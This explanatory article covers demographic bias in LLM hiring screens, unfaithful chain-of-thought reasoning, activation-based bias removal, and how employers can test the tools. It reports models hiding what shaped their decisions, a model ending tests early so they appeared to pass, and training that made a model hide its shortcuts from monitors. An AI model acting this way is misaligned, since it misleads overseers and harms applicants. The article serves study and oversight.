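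They tested commercial models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested four open models, which anyone can download and modify: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### What realistic details changed

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The simplest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another was to check for hidden assumptions. The other two explicitly prohibited both harming and favouring disadvantaged groups. When the prompts contained little other context, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were about two percentage points or less.

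The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as its name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the three commercial models recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. Mistral's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, and some combinations of model, instruction and employer reached 15. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less.

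Gaps of this size could matter legally. Mistral recommended about 40% of candidates in the realistic setting, so an 11-point gap around that average would mean rates of roughly 45% and 34%. The impact ratio would then be 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about as large. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates, and the cause remains unclear.

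Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its software, find no bias, and later introduce bias by adding a sentence to the prompt about how selective it is.

Removing names may not prevent bias either. In another test, the researchers removed names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The open models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not explain the whole gap.

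Every scenario included an anti-bias instruction, so the study can't show whether the instructions reduced the gaps. Because gaps appeared despite the instructions, an employer can't treat such an instruction as evidence of fair results.

### What the written reasons left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for references to race or sex, and had GPT-4o check it too. They found none, even in tests with clear gaps in interview rates. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can generate long reasoning before it answers. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned this.

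In one pair, the same résumé appeared under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". It showed about 20 years of experience in military and government IT. Claude's reasoning described Williams's skills as transferable and recommended an interview, but cited Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company and recommended rejection. Each explanation looks sensible alone, so a recruiter who saw only Baker's file would have no reason to suspect that his name had mattered.

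A model's written reasoning is part of its output. It may influence the decision, as the disappearing gap in the Meta test suggests, but it may also omit other influences. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the written steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé takes few steps, so a model can reach a decision without writing them out and still generate a plausible justification.

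Anthropic's earlier *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured such omissions directly by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning disclosed its use of the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, reported a much more encouraging figure for the same model. The test asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and counted how often they justified the same answer to both. The rate reached 13% for some models in commercial use, but was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The two results are compatible, because a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out a hint that changed its answer.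 The hint experiment is closer to hiring, because a candidate's name can also change the result without appearing in the reasons.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that cheated by ending software tests early so they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. A mention of race in a model's reasoning is therefore a strong warning, though the lack of one gives little reassurance.

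Training can make a model's written reasons even less reassuring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

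The run was not part of any model that Google released. But it suggests that if a provider of hiring software penalised every reference to race or sex in the model's reasoning, the reasons would look less biased while the gap in interview rates might be just as large.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

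One response is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own into readable text. Lindsey considers such tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The translation is a kind of post-hoc explanation, so, as with LIME and SHAP, it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its output.

### Correcting the model from the inside

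Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal activity. Each layer of a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. If those numbers shift consistently when a candidate is Black instead of White, that shift is a direction linked to race, and researchers can cancel movement along it.

To find the direction, the researchers gave each model short artificial scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differed in the person's race. They averaged the model's internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other, scaling each number by how much it normally varies. They did the same for sex, then calculated the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.

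When the model processed a real résumé, they moved its internal numbers to both midpoints:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here v is the original list of numbers and v′ is the corrected one. The direction is u, the midpoint is b, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction. Σ adds up the corrections for race and sex. Suppose text about Black candidates averages 4 along the race direction and text about White candidates averages −2, so the midpoint is 1. Résumés that measure 3.5 and −1.5 both move to 1, so the model can no longer use this measurement to treat them differently.

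The correction applies at every layer and to every piece of text. It removes only what lies along the chosen directions, so information about race could remain in other forms, and the researchers had to test the models again. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The correction also worked when the only signal of race was a college, although it was derived from artificial scenarios with more explicit signals.

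The side effects varied. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates it recommended in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
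| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Removing bias seems unlikely to explain all of the 13.5-percentage-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate after the correction, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to it. No racial gap in this setting was larger than 11 points, and gaps by sex were generally smaller, so even raising every group to the most favoured group's rate should have added less than 13.5 points.

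An employer using this model would have interviewed a quarter more people. The study has no record of who would have done the job well, so it is unknown whether the additional people deserved interviews. Treating identical résumés equally is one part of fairness, and a model could do that and still choose badly among all applicants.

The evidence is limited to four open models, two traits and a handful of hiring prompts. The researchers did not apply the correction to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. They compared only Black with White and male with female candidates, left out age and disability, and used no detailed job descriptions. A new version of a model would need new directions and a new test. The correction's advantage over Amsterdam's reweighting is that it worked on résumés quite unlike the data used to create it, but nobody has reported trying it on live applications.

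### Do newer models have the same bias?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested an automated method for finding biases that models don't mention, using the same set of résumés. It found a bias favouring women in five of seven models. The effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points it cites from Karvonen and Marks, possibly because the models reasoned before deciding. The method also found that one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, a bias nobody had been looking for. Models differed in how much their reasoning left out, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about demographic factors.

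The largest of these tests, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Thirteen models also judged pairs that differed by sex. The table gives five examples, in percentage points.

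| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 in favour of White names | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 in favour of Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White or male candidates. Its racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap economists found by sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Every later model either favoured Black or female candidates or showed no gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to control their models' behaviour first overshot and have since moved closer to neutral. They consider bias in either direction unfair.

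The encouraging result for GPT-5.4-mini comes from a simple prompt. It gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but did not describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. The researchers also switched off reasoning. A more detailed prompt might change the result considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash's racial gap was 0.4 points here and at least 6 points when Karvonen and Marks added Meta's description. The résumés and jobs also differed, so the description may not account for all of the difference. GPT-5.4-mini would have to pass a more realistic test before an employer could rely on it.

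A small gap in overall rates can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 percentage points overall, yet changing the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs. Only the Black candidate got through in about 2,180 pairs, and only the White candidate in about 1,460. Most of these reversals cancel out in the overall rates, even though each one involves a rejection that depended on the name.

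*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. It traced part of this to alignment, the stage of training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Inside the models, alignment shifted disability towards lower hiring odds and shifted race and sex towards higher odds. A provider could therefore truthfully report that its software no longer disadvantages women or Black applicants, even though disabled applicants do worse than before.

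### What an employer can test from outside

Employers that use someone else's model usually can't inspect or correct its internal workings. They also have reason not to rely on the provider's word. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research which found that claims about reducing bias in commercial hiring tools often lacked support. Recruiters may not correct for a tool's bias either. The same paper describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI that had racial preferences, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. They deferred to the AI far more than the Italian and German professionals did.

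Pinacho-Davidson (2026) argues in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* that organisations in this position should concentrate on testing their own application. General tests can show how a model tends to behave, but the deployer knows the specific instructions, users and people affected. For an employer, this means testing the complete setup, including the company description, the job advertisement and the number of interviews available.

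Suppose an employer tests its screening software with paired inputs, making a male and a female version of each of 1,000 closed applications. In 60 pairs only the woman gets an interview, and in 30 only the man does. In the other 910, both versions get the same result, so the gap is 3 percentage points in favour of women, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 3 points in favour of men to 9 in favour of women, and the employer couldn't tell which group the software favoured.

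Because the employer chooses the names, it doesn't need to know any real applicant's sex or ethnicity, which avoids much of the difficulty that data protection law creates for bias testing. It can test for disability similarly, for example by adding membership of a disabled professionals' network to one version of the résumé and membership of a comparable network to the other. Age is harder to test, because changing a graduation date also changes how much experience the person appears to have.

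Comparing pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's group doesn't reveal proxies such as career breaks, because a break hurts both versions equally. The employer also needs to compare real selection rates between groups, preferably among applicants whom people have independently judged to be qualified.

A difference in those rates could come from the software, from who applied, or from the judgements about who was qualified. The paired test helps narrow down the cause. If changing the name makes no difference but qualified women still do worse, the employer should look for proxies.

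It should also report the worst results, since an average can conceal them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with a privacy test of an early version of GPT-4. Under the easiest condition, the model revealed none of the email addresses in its prompt. After seeing one example answer that disclosed an address, it revealed 51%, and after three examples, 84%. The average of 45% would hide that the model protected the addresses only under the easiest condition. Similarly, an employer could find no gap across all its vacancies while the software favours men for engineering jobs and women for administrative ones.

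OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. An employer that had added points to Black applicants' scores to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would have made GPT-4o-mini's bias worse. Employers should rerun a fixed set of test pairs whenever the model changes and record the exact version each time. Adding some new pairs would help show whether the result holds beyond the fixed set.

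The employer should also test the model after changing the company description or setting a stricter limit on interviews, because such changes were enough to create gaps between demographic groups in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. Testing after an update only protects applicants if the employer can act on the result. Its contract should therefore require the provider to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available until the employer has tested the new one.
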